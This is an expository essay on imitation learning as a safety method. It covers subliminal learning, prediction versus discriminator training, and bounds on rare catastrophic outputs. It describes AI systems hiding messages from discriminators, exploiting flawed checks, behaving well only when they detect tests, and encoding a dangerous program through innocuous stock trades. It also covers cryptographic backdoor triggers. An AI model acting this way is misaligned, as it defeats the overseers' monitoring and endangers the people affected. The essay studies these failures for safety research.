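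Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, built a detector that uses the whole data set. With access to the original model, it searches for an instruction that makes the model likely to produce the observed numbers. In theory, the teacher's true instruction gives the lowest average prediction error, and any other instruction raises that error by the KL divergence between the numbers the model would write under the true instruction and under the other one. In tests with four animals, the detector recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never did. So a discriminator with the right model and method can find differences that a human reader or a weak discriminator would miss.

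Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the preference passes from teacher to student. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which affects what it says about animals and, slightly, which numbers it chooses. A student that learns to predict the numbers acquires a similar shift, which changes what it says about animals too. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The student's preference is thus a by-product of imitation, which supports Christiano's reservation about behaviour that training neither rewards nor penalises.

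Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 0.9% under another.

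Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between different models, though usually much weaker. They then replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequency of each number. After this change, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5–36% in larger OLMo models. So for Pythia, a discriminator could find much of the hidden signal by counting how often each number occurred.

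None of these studies trained a generator against a discriminator, and their teachers were language models rather than people. They still show that an output can look harmless to one reader and strongly affect another, in this case a copy of the same model that trains on it. Christiano's Eva would have to consider who will use an output as well as what it looks like.

This matters especially for bootstrapping, in which each new system learns from people working with earlier ones. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler chain without people. They trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the owl-preferring model generated, and repeated this for ten generations. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about animals. The first students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers,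 and the tenth generation in 21.1%. These figures come from three chains, two of which were selected because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

The tenth-generation students mentioned owls when given the standard system prompt, but stopped when the researchers removed it. Even without the prompt, their internal activity was shifted towards that of the owl-loving teachers on every question. A discriminator that looked for owls in the answers given without the prompt would have found none.

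## Is it better to train the system to predict human outputs?

To prevent hidden messages, Jessica Taylor proposed doing without the discriminator. A single system reads the beginning of a text that a person wrote and gives a probability for the next bit. The trainers reveal the bit, score the prediction and move on to the next one. After training, the system imitates the person by drawing a bit at random using its own probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. Language models now do the same with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. On Arbital, Taylor called the wider family of methods "retrodiction", because the system must show in hindsight that the person's actual answer was likely.

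### What the score rewards

The usual score is the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the bit that actually came next. Added up over a whole text x, these scores come to ln M(x). On average over the person's texts,

average score = −entropy(H) − KL(H‖M)

where the entropy, −Σ H(x) ln H(x), measures how unpredictable the person is. Training cannot change the entropy, so the only way to raise the score is to lower KL(H‖M). The machine that says "yes" 60% of the time, when the human says it 70% of the time, averages −0.6325. A perfect imitator would average −0.6109, and the gap of 0.0216 is the KL divergence found earlier.

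This score penalizes the system for hiding messages. Suppose the system gives half of its probability to photos with encrypted messages in them, which people never produce. That leaves only half for ordinary photos, so the system loses ln 2, or about 0.69, on every photo the person really took. It loses this much even if nobody could detect the messages, although it would lose only about a millionth if it hid a message in one photo in a million. Training by prediction does not keep out every hidden influence, however, since the students in the subliminal learning experiments were trained this way and still picked up their teachers' preferences.

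### When predicting is harder than writing

A text can be easy to write but very hard to predict from left to right. Cao and Vempala give the example of a large number followed by its prime factors. A writer can pick the primes, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. A predictor has to factor the product to predict the primes, which is believed to be infeasible when the primes are large enough.

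To address this difficulty, Taylor proposed a version with auxiliary data, in which the system predicts some underlying data A and a fixed function f turns A into the text S. Taylor's example of A was a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar. For the factoring text, A could be the two primes, and f would multiply them and write out the text.

The trainers still need to know how likely the person's text was, and several values of A may lead to the same text:

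p(S) = Σ p(A), over every A with f(A) = S

There are usually far too many terms to add up, so Taylor suggested *importance sampling*. This method uses a second distribution, q, conditioned on the finished text, to sample values of A that would produce it. The average of p(A)/q(A) over these samples equals p(S), as long as q gives every such value a nonzero probability.

The phrase "old books and maps", for instance, has two parse trees, since the maps may or may not be old. Suppose the system gives the trees probabilities of 3 and 1 in a million, which makes 4 in a million for the phrase. If q proposes each tree half the time, the two estimates are 6 and 2 in a million, and they average 4. But the score uses logarithms, and the average of the two logarithms corresponds to only 3.5 in a million. If q proposes the trees 75% and 25% of the time, both estimates are exactly 4 in a million. In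 general,

average of ln( p(A) / q(A) ) ≤ ln p(S)

with equality only when q proposes each A exactly as often as it really lies behind the text. A bad q therefore lowers the average score and never inflates it, so the trainers can safely improve p and q together. Once training is over, the system needs only p and f.

Christiano said this looked a lot like a variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that trains on the same lower bound. He asked whether the method would fail on some distributions that the system was powerful enough to produce. Taylor and colleagues gave a partial answer in MIRI's agenda, noting that variational autoencoders can imitate people efficiently only with "reversible" algorithms. In the primes example, q can read off the primes if the text includes them. If the person writes down only the product, a GAN's generator can still imitate this by multiplying two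 primes, but q would have to factor the product to recover A. Taylor expected the auxiliary version to be easier than predicting bit by bit, but thought it might still be harder than adversarial training.

### Telling a bad imitation from a good one

Taylor was also concerned that one can't tell from a prediction score whether an imitation is good in absolute terms. In the Sudoku example, the discriminator detects a generator that can't solve the puzzles. But a predictor that gives the right digit a 90% probability in each of 50 empty squares gives the complete solution a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Only about one in 200 of its grids will be correct, yet it scores just 5.3 points below a perfect predictor.

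The trainers know that a perfect predictor would score zero on a Sudoku, because there is only one solution, but they don't know the best possible score on an essay, because they don't know the entropy of the person's writing. A score of −1,000 on an essay might be close to the best possible or might hide a serious failure, and a loss of 5.3 points would be hard to notice.

This drawback matters less if the designers train the system by prediction, which does not reward it for hiding anything, and then use a discriminator only to test for failures like the unsolved Sudoku.

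### How text GANs fared

From about 2016, researchers tried to train text generators against discriminators, which had already worked for images. They hoped to avoid *exposure bias*, in which a model trained to predict human text must later continue its own text, and its errors build up as they do in behavioural cloning. A GAN's generator instead trains on its own output from the start.

Training a text generator against a discriminator was difficult because words are discrete. An image generator can use the discriminator's feedback to make a pixel slightly darker, but a text generator can't adjust the word "cat" slightly. SeqGAN, an early system, instead used the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning. SeqGAN and most of its successors also relied on pretraining by ordinary prediction.

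*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) compared GANs with language models by measuring how many bits each needed per character of Wikipedia text. A GAN's probabilities were estimated by sampling its next character 2,000 times. Random guessing needs 4.75 bits, and the language models needed between 1.19 and 1.40. SeqGAN needed 1.85 after pretraining, and adversarial training against the discriminator worsened this to 1.99. A GAN without pretraining needed about 3.31.

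This scale favours predictors, since it measures what they are trained to do. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) instead measured the quality and variety of the generated text. In one test, a fixed random network generated the "real" text, so they could calculate exactly how plausible each generated sentence was. At the normal temperature, a predictor scored 9.40 (lower is better), while four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. At a temperature of 0.4, the predictor scored 5.50, better than all four. Lowering the temperature reduces variety, but when they varied it for both kinds of system, predictors consistently produced better text than GANs at the same level of variety. They had also given their own GAN six times as many tuning trials as the predictor.

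Weak measures had hidden the difference. *BLEU* counts the short word sequences that generated text shares with real text. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018), a language model and a GAN had almost equal BLEU scores, 0.204 and 0.197, although one of the GAN's sentences began "a young woman is sitting on a into into". The GAN was about five times as far from human text as the language model (1.464 against 0.273) on a measure that compares the whole distribution of generated sentences with that of real ones.

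*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) presented the best case for text GANs. Its ScratchGAN model used no pretraining and roughly matched a predictor on several measures of quality and variety. But on real news sentences, its average uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to choosing among 154 equally likely words, compared with 42 for the predictor. ScratchGAN could write plausible sentences while giving low probability to much of what people write.

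### Why the two aims nearly coincide

*Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) argues that adversarial training is a roundabout way of improving predictions. Suppose a discriminator detects a model's text because it uses "the" less often than people do. The obvious correction is to make "the" more likely, which also raises the probability of the human text. The paper shows that, for a broad class of models, the slope of KL(H‖M) with respect to each parameter equals the advantage of a matching discriminator. When none of these discriminators has any advantage, the model is also the best predictor in its class.

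Training a model to predict human outputs and training it to be indistinguishable from them lead to different results when the model is too limited. If a model can only represent all ages from 0 to some maximum as equally common, the best predictor must set the maximum at the age of the oldest living person, which was 119 when the example was written. Any lower maximum would give that person's age a probability of zero. But this model puts a sixth of the population at 100 or over, which a discriminator would notice immediately, and a lower maximum would fool it more often.

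Cao and Vempala's theorem about discriminators of limited size and running time extends this link to whole passages. By minimising prediction error at only two model sizes, trainers can ensure with probability at least 0.9 that no such discriminator of size up to ℓ, with a window of k tokens, has an advantage greater than ε. The network needs at most a constant times k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ nodes, however long the documents are.

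The proof turns a discriminator into a better predictor:

1. Suppose some discriminator has an advantage of α, because it flags the model's passages more often than real ones.
2. Multiply the model's probability for each flagged passage by e^(−α), in a suitable set of windows that do not overlap, and rescale. This lowers the prediction error by at least α²/(4k) per token.
3. A slightly larger network can carry out this correction. If the best slightly larger network improves on the current one by less than ε²/(4k), no discriminator within the limits can have an advantage of ε.
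4. The error is finite to begin with, so it can fall by that amount only a limited number of times. At most model sizes it doesn't, and a size picked at random from a large enough range will do.

With a margin of 0.1 and a window of ten tokens, the threshold in step 3 is 0.00025 per token. The trainers don't have to build a discriminator or know what one would look for. Andrew Yao showed a similar result in cryptography in 1982, that anyone who can tell a string from random bits can also predict its next bit better than chance.

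The theorem's assumptions are strong. It concerns recurrent networks, but most current language models are transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible error for each network size on the true distribution of text, and does not specify how much text that would take. The discriminator judges k tokens that follow a human-written passage, so the guarantee does not directly cover a system that has been continuing its own text for pages.

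The network's running time may also grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts. A small discriminator can check a factorisation by multiplying, so a network that passes its test has to find the factors. So Taylor was right to worry that prediction might be computationally harder, at least for texts like these. For other texts, the theorem shows that the two methods are much more alike than they seemed in 2016, because a good enough predictor will also pass the discriminator's test.

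### The return of discriminators

Discriminators returned to language-model training in late 2025, partly because of the problem that had led Taylor to auxiliary data. Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but recorded human answers rarely include the reasoning behind them. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, considered this sum impractical to compute and trained a critic instead. The critic is given an expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, and its guesses would be useless as a reward.

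Other researchers wanted to copy commercial models that output text but not probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation, which trains a small student model to write answers that a discriminator can't tell from those of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) used a much simpler discriminator whose only inputs are eight features of an answer, such as its length and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. Despite the title, the main experiments used demonstrations written by GPT-5.1.

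The table compares training by prediction alone with training that uses a discriminator. Higher is better.

| Study | Demonstrations | Measure | Prediction alone | With a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat | Score from GPT-4o | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | Expert answers | Accuracy, making 24 from four numbers | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | Expert answers | Accuracy, mathematics | 42.3% | 57.5% |
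| Cai and colleagues | Human poems | Wins against the human poem | 5.9% | 25.0% |
| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Wins against the original model | 79.0% | 85.8% |

The discriminator accounts for only part of these gains. The systems in the last column were also trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs, and those of Cai and colleagues learned to reason before answering. Where a program could check the answers, rewarding correct ones worked better, with scores of 57.7% on the number puzzle and 66.2% in mathematics. All these scores measure how good the outputs are, not how closely they resemble the demonstrations. Chi and colleagues' student, like GAIL's humanoid, outscored its demonstrator (51.7).

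The experiments support Christiano's advice from 2015 to train the discriminator against past strategies as well as the latest one. When Cai and colleagues removed the store of old answers from a smaller model's training, the model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any one component. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) drew half of the discriminator's examples from recent rounds of training, which improved on Chi and colleagues' method by 1 to 2 points. In one run, the discriminator also did worse than chance only once, compared with six times under Chi and colleagues' method. Freezing the discriminator was much worse. In Chi and colleagues' test, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

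Some newer systems do imitate people. *GLARE* (2026) trains a model to continue meetings as the participants did. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) has a language model compare a real user's reply with an imitation and rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it is that the human wrote the imitation. Ratings above 5 earn no extra reward, because an imitation that seems much more human than the real reply has probably exploited the judge.

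Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, came closest to Houshalter's proposal, apparently without knowing of it. Their generator receives a reward only if its answer passes an automatic check, and the reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. As Houshalter suggested, the discriminator needs to train only on correct answers. In a test on repairing faulty programs, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed as small as those of human programmers. When the reward came from the automatic check alone, the model rewrote whole programs.

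Accuracy did not improve when the discriminator was used without the check. The discriminator had learned to recognize what human repairs look like, but not to tell whether a repair works. Taylor's Sudoku argument assumes that the discriminator can check the solution, which this one could not do.

None of these teams built a test of safety, though Wiliński and colleagues present their method as a way to align models. The result closest to the hopes of 2015 comes from another experiment by Damani and colleagues, who deliberately left a flaw in the automatic check. A model trained on the check alone learned to exploit the flaw instead of solving the problems. With a discriminator trained on human-style solutions, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the cheating nearly disappeared. However, cheating that earns reward soon becomes common during training, which gives a discriminator plenty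 of examples to learn from.

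## What does passing the test imply about rare, consequential outputs?

A generator that passes the test cannot produce catastrophic outputs much more often than the human does, provided that the discriminators can recognise such outputs. Let B be a set of catastrophic outputs, such as instructions that would make a hospital pump deliver a fatal dose. Suppose that no discriminator in a certain class has an advantage above ε, where the advantage is again the difference between how often it flags the machine's outputs and how often it flags the human's. If the class includes a discriminator that flags the outputs in B and nothing else, its advantage is M(B) − H(B), so

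M(B) ≤ H(B) + ε

This makes precise the claim in Arbital's copy of Christiano's post that Eva, the discriminator, could treat catastrophic consequences as evidence that an output came from Arthur, the machine. If Hugh, the human, produces an output in B once in a billion uses and Arthur does so once in 10,000, then Eva, starting from even odds, should be 99.999% sure that an output in B came from Arthur.

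Real discriminators make mistakes, which loosen the bound. Suppose one catches a fraction c of the machine's catastrophic outputs and also flags a fraction f of everything the human writes. It flags at least c·M(B) of the machine's outputs, so c·M(B) can't exceed f + ε, and

M(B) ≤ (f + ε) / c

A discriminator that detects half of the catastrophes and flags one human output in 1,000 cannot rule out a catastrophe rate of one in 500, even if ε is zero. If no discriminator in the class can detect the catastrophe at all, as with an encrypted message, passing the test puts no bound on the catastrophe rate.

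A small ε is also hard to achieve. Cao and Vempala's theorem guarantees one for a whole class of discriminators, but its bound on network size grows as 1/ε⁴. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.0001 multiplies that bound by 10¹².

### A harmful output once in 10,000 uses

The bound adds ε to the human's rate, and ε may be far larger than that rate. Take a generator that copies the human perfectly, except that once in 10,000 uses it produces a harmful output that the human never would. The best discriminator guesses "machine" when it sees the harmful output and "human" otherwise. It is right every time the human answered, and once in 10,000 times when the machine did, which gives an accuracy of

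½ (1 + 0.0001) = 50.005%

The table compares this generator with two others that differ only in how often the harmful output occurs.

| | Once in 100 | Once in 10,000 | Once in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on one output | 50.5% | 50.005% | 50.00005% |
| Chance that 10,000 outputs include no harmful one | almost 0 | 37% | 99% |
| Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | about 300 | about 30,000 | about 3 million |
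| Expected harmful outputs in a million uses | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

In practice, nobody could distinguish an accuracy of 50.005% from guessing. When Eva sees one output from each player, her best accuracy against this generator is also 50.005%, but the share of n rounds she gets right has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n from luck alone. The extra 0.005 percentage points would equal two standard deviations only after 400 million rounds.

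Testers who look for the harmful output itself need far fewer tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that ln(1/η)/p random tests are enough to see an event of probability p, if the testers accept a chance η of missing it. With p at 0.0001 and η at 5%, that is about 30,000 tests. But the testers must be able to recognise the event, and they can't learn what to look for from a discriminator's overall accuracy.

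Even 30,000 tests are few compared with the number of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations of language models typically use hundreds or thousands of questions, while deployed models answer billions a day. If testers found no harmful outputs among three million, they could be 95% confident that the rate of harmful outputs was below about one in a million. At a billion uses a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 harmful outputs daily.

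How much a rare harmful output matters depends on the damage it does. If one use in 10,000 produces a harmful output, the average cost per use is a hundredth of a cent when each harmful output costs $1, and $100 when each costs $1 million. The discriminator's accuracy is the same in both cases, because it depends on how often the outputs differ from human ones and not on the damage they do.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* argues that designers can focus on average performance when no single action matters much, because they can keep training the system on the decisions it actually faces. His earlier post *Learning with catastrophes*, from May 2016, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He wrote that ordinary machine learning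 typically has no reliable way to avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. The additive bound suits low-stakes decisions well, but for catastrophes ε would have to be far below one divided by the total number of uses.

### Which divergence penalises a rare output?

Training can remove the harmful output only if that output noticeably increases the measure that training minimises. For the generator that fails once in 10,000 uses, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about ½ × 0.0001 × ln 2, or 0.000035 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Ho and Ermon define the divergence without the factor of ½, which doubles the figure.

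Harmless differences can incur a much larger penalty. In the example of the human who says "yes" 70% of the time, a machine that says it 69.2% of the time incurs the same penalty of 0.000035, and one that says it 60% of the time incurs about 160 times as much. Training can therefore reduce the penalty more by correcting ordinary habits than by removing the harmful output.

KL(H‖M), the divergence that predictive training reduces, is also small, at about 0.0001 (−ln 0.9999). The fault increases it only by making the machine give every ordinary output 0.01% less probability than it should.

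The opposite divergence, KL(M‖H), gives an infinite penalty here, as safety seems to require, but only because the human's rate is exactly zero. If the human would produce the harmful output once in a billion uses, KL(M‖H) would be about 0.001.

Examples of human behaviour alone are not enough to determine which of these values is right. Suppose trainers collect a million human outputs and find no harmful ones. The true rate of harmful outputs may be zero, which makes the divergence infinite. But it may also be as high as three in a million, the upper 95% confidence limit, which makes the divergence only about 0.00025.

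A discriminator can partly make up for this missing information. An ideal GAN discriminator would give the harmful output zero probability of being human, so the generator would receive the strongest possible signal against it. But a real discriminator has to learn this from examples, and a batch of 1,000 generator outputs has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a similar problem with using KL divergence to fit a simplified model of a network's internal activity. A feature that tracks lethality might help predict catastrophes but be almost useless for describing typical behaviour. Because KL divergence is an average, the fitting process may leave that feature out.

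### Inputs that the test never draws

So far, the test and real use have involved the same mix of questions. If some kinds of question are more common in use, the bound weakens in proportion. When no question is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the machine's rate of catastrophic outputs in use is at most

r × (H(B) + ε)

where H(B) is the human's rate on the test questions. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers test mostly on clear roads and then sell to someone who lives in a snowy region. If snow occurs in one test trip in 1,000 and on every trip the owner takes, r is 1,000. An ε of 0.0001 then allows catastrophes on up to 10% of the owner's trips, even if the human never causes one. If the test includes no snow at all, there is no limit.

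Srivastava also proves that no clever analysis of the test results can make up for missing inputs. Consider a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on certain *trigger* inputs. These make up a share p of the test inputs and a share δ of the inputs in use. Let L be the difference in average harm between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, any method of estimating the harm in use has an average error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

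(δL / 4) × (1 − p)^m

For example, if L is 1 and triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs but every input in use, the error after 10,000 tests is at least 0.23. There is a 90% chance that none of those tests includes a trigger. In that case the two models give the same results, so no estimate can be close for both.

Asking the same questions repeatedly may not help either. Jones and colleagues define a question's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. They found that this probability is small but nonzero for many questions, including some that the model usually refuses to answer. An overall rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 could mean that every question has this chance of getting one, or that one question in 10,000 always gets one. Suppose testers ask 1,000 different questions 100 times each. They will almost certainly see a harmful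 answer in the first case, but have only a 9.5% chance of seeing one in the second.

A discriminator that chooses its own questions can do better if it has some idea which questions trigger harmful behaviour. Srivastava constructs worst-case models whose triggers are scattered at random, so every new question has the same chance p of being a trigger, however carefully the tester chooses it. The chance of finding a trigger in m questions is then at most m × p. In a further construction, the triggers depend on a mathematical function that only the holder of a secret can reverse. The holder can trigger the harmful behaviour every time, while a tester without the secret has practically no chance of finding it.

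These constructions show that some unsafe models would pass the test, but not that training against a discriminator would produce them. The snow example requires only that the test doesn't match how people use the system, so it could happen without cryptography or bad luck.

### Long chains of decisions

Small differences between single decisions can also add up. If each of n independent decisions is within total variation distance ε of the human's, the distance between whole sequences can reach 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.001, a discriminator can judge one decision with at most 50.05% accuracy. Over 1,000 decisions, the distance can reach 0.63, so the additive bound no longer rules out much.

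Jessica Taylor raised this problem in a July 2015 comment on *The AI, the best human advisor*, Armstrong's post about the boxed adviser. Taylor wrote that each of a thousand decisions might contribute a little to building a dangerous AI, for instance by leaving a few bits on some computer. Armstrong replied that the resulting AI would be very strong evidence that an AI had been in the box, and that his design penalises such evidence.

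Taylor answered with an example. Every minute, the AI adviser decides whether to make a stock trade. Another computer records a 1 for a trade and a 0 for no trade, and after a million minutes, or nearly two years, it runs the record as a program. The adviser's choices produce the code of a dangerous AI. A human would make any one of these choices with a probability close to 50%, but the probability that a human would make all of them is about 1 in 2^1,000,000.

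If about half of the code is 1s, a discriminator that judges single minutes can do no better than chance. A discriminator that reads the entire record could in principle do almost perfectly, but only if it can recognise the hidden program. Armstrong's reply also depends on comparing whole futures, so it does not apply to Christiano's Eva, who compares outputs before anyone acts on them. Taylor concluded that extremely cautious operators might use the scheme to get rich only once. Armstrong accepted the problem and said he knew of many solutions but considered them "kludges".

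Judging single steps also reduces the advantage a discriminator can gain from rare events. Suppose one run in 100 ends in a crash and each run has 1,000 steps. A discriminator that judges whole runs can reach an advantage of 0.01 by flagging crashes. If it judges single steps, as in GAIL, flagging crashes gives an advantage of only 0.00001, because one step in 100,000 is a crash. It can do better only if the steps before the crash also look unusual.

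Random checks may miss the one step that matters, as Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* illustrates with a different training scheme. A system must determine whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, its overseer asks the same question about each half of the range and sees whether the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one half at random and repeats the check until a single number is left to verify by hand. If the system's one mistake is classifying 1 as prime, its final answer is wrong, but the overseer discovers the mistake only about once in 8,000 attempts.

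### Telling a test from real use

Christiano proposed fixing unrepresentative tests by drawing them from real use. In the scheme described in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, any decision may be selected as a test, but only after the system has made it. If the system cannot predict which decisions will be selected, there can be no noticeable difference between the decisions that people check and the ones they don't, so r is 1 in the notation above. If the car's owner drives in snow, the tests include driving in snow.

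The guarantee covers the rate of harmful outputs, but the checks may be slow to reveal one. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggested consulting a human on perhaps 0.001% of decisions, so that one person could oversee many machines. If one output in 10,000 were harmful, a check would first find one after about a billion uses and about 100,000 harmful outputs. Christiano's post on adversarial errors makes a similar calculation. If people check 1% of decisions, what counts as one "mistake" for the learner is about 99 unchecked bad decisions followed by one that receives negative feedback. In his imitation game, the check comes before the action takes effect, so it would block the last bad decision but not the other 99.

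The guarantee also fails if the generator can distinguish tests from real use. Christiano's five-case protocol therefore required that the AI be unable to identify which case it was in. Suppose a generator detects 99% of the tests and produces the harmful output only when it doesn't detect one. The rate in tests then falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million, while the rate in real use stays the same. For a 95% chance of seeing the harmful output, the testers need about three million tests instead of 30,000.

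Selecting tests at random removes the most obvious clue that a system is being tested, but others remain. Before release, all uses are tests, and a system may notice differences between a training exercise and a situation with real money or real patients. Arbital describes a scenario, which Christiano called outlandish, where aliens breed humans to solve challenges and the humans come to care about other things as well. If the humans learn that one challenge has real consequences, they might deliberately give a poor answer to escape. Similarly, training that keeps whatever performs well could select a system that performs well only because this helps it survive, and such a system might behave differently once the stakes are high.

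Christiano's answer was to keep testing and training the system after release. Each time the system departs from the intended behaviour, it performs worse than one that does not, which limits the number of departures. This works if people can tolerate a few failures, but not if a single failure would be catastrophic.

### What the one-in-10,000 case leaves out

The case is deliberately unfavourable to the test, because it assumes a generator with one rare fault and no others. The incentives in Christiano's game discourage that fault, since a harmful output gains Arthur nothing and loses him the round if Eva recognises it. If Arthur could work out his best strategy exactly, he would never produce a harmful output that Hugh would not. The weakness is in how Arthur learns, because the fault lowers his average score by only 0.0001 points per round, and a learner that improves by trial and error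 gets no direct feedback about the fault until it shows up in a check.

A discriminator may also detect a dangerous generator long before it causes a disaster, because rare disasters often result from common habits. Suppose a human driver leaves a safe gap to the car ahead on 95% of trips, while a machine does so on only 85%. The machine's habit of following too closely causes a serious crash once in 10,000 trips. Testers who wait for a crash need about 30,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A discriminator that checks the gaps can tell the two drivers apart with about 95% accuracy after only 90 trips. Training that corrects the habit would also prevent many of the crashes, even if none had ever occurred in a test.

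The Alignment Research Center also argues that catastrophic actions are so complex that an AI system won't take them by chance. This favours the test and supports Christiano's view that imitation makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. But many serious harms are simple. A program can misplace a decimal point and multiply a dose by ten, or delete the wrong folder with a single command, and its ordinary outputs may contain no sign that it will do so.

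## How have systems trained against a discriminator behaved in rare cases?

Most of the evidence on rare failures comes from simulated robots and cars trained with GAIL, which rewards a learner for states and actions that a discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. If a learner fails more often than its demonstrator, that counts against the test only if the learner passed it. If a discriminator could still tell the two apart when training ended, the failures show only that the imitation was poor. The studies mostly measure costs, crashes and distances rather than the discriminator's final accuracy, so readers have to judge from other results how close the match was.

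### The worst tenth of runs

Ho and Ermon had reported GAIL's average scores, which reveal little about its worst runs. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) examined such runs on five of the same tasks, using the same demonstrators and the numbers of demonstrations that had given Ho and Ermon their best results. The demonstrators were programs, so the study concerns imitation of a machine rather than a person.

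Their main measure, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), comes from finance. At a level of 0.9, it is the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. If nine runs in ten cost 1 and the tenth costs 100, the average cost is 10.9 but the CVaR is 100. For a random cost Z and a level α,

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }

The ν that gives the minimum is the *value at risk*, the cost that a share α of runs do not exceed. In the example, ν is 1, so the formula gives 1 + (0.1 × 99)/0.1 = 100.

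Each figure in the table is the average score in the worst tenth of runs (the 0.9 level, with the sign reversed), so higher is better. The last column shows the method Santara and colleagues proposed as an improvement.

| Task | Demonstrations | Demonstrator | GAIL | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 18 | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 25 | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
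| Walker | 25 | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

On four of the five tasks, GAIL's worst runs were worse than the demonstrator's. The gap was largest on Humanoid, where the score that nine in ten runs met or exceeded was 9,840 for the demonstrator and 2,641 for GAIL. In histograms of 250 runs on Hopper and Humanoid, GAIL also produced very low-scoring runs more often than the demonstrator did.

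These figures are rough because Santara and colleagues calculated each one from 50 runs, so every entry is an average of only the worst five or so. On Walker, the demonstrator appears to have a worse tail than GAIL, but the difference would have vanished if one of the demonstrator's five worst runs had scored 5,400 instead of close to zero, which would have raised its average by 1,080. The failures are also not very rare, since a measure of the worst tenth detects what goes wrong once in ten or twenty runs.

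The Humanoid result probably reflects poor imitation in general. Ho and Ermon's GAIL policy averaged 10,201 on this task with a third as many demonstrations. The policy that Santara and colleagues tested averaged 1,299 in its worst tenth of runs, so its other runs would have had to average about 11,200 to match that figure, far above the demonstrator's overall mean of 9,575. It was therefore probably worse on average too, and a good discriminator could have distinguished it from the demonstrator by its ordinary runs.

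### Risk-averse imitation learning

Santara and colleagues' method, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds the CVaR of a run's total cost to GAIL's objective, with a weight between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the task. The discriminator assigns this cost, since the learner has no access to the true one. Training therefore gives extra weight to the tenth of the learner's runs that look least like the demonstrator's. If the CVaR's level were set to zero, it would be the ordinary average, and the method would reduce to GAIL.

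The method improved the worst tenth of runs on all five tasks, and on three of them it did better than the demonstrator. This suggests that GAIL's discriminator could detect many of the bad runs, but that ordinary GAIL training gave them too little weight to remove them. The extra term can reduce runs whose true cost is high only if the discriminator also gives them a high cost, so it must be able to tell them from the demonstrator's.

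Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, doubted part of this result. They used the same GAIL program and did not see such poor tails. They pointed out that the simulated robots are deterministic, so the only randomness in a run comes from the policy. They also thought one published formula for training RAIL was wrong, and corrected it in their own tests.

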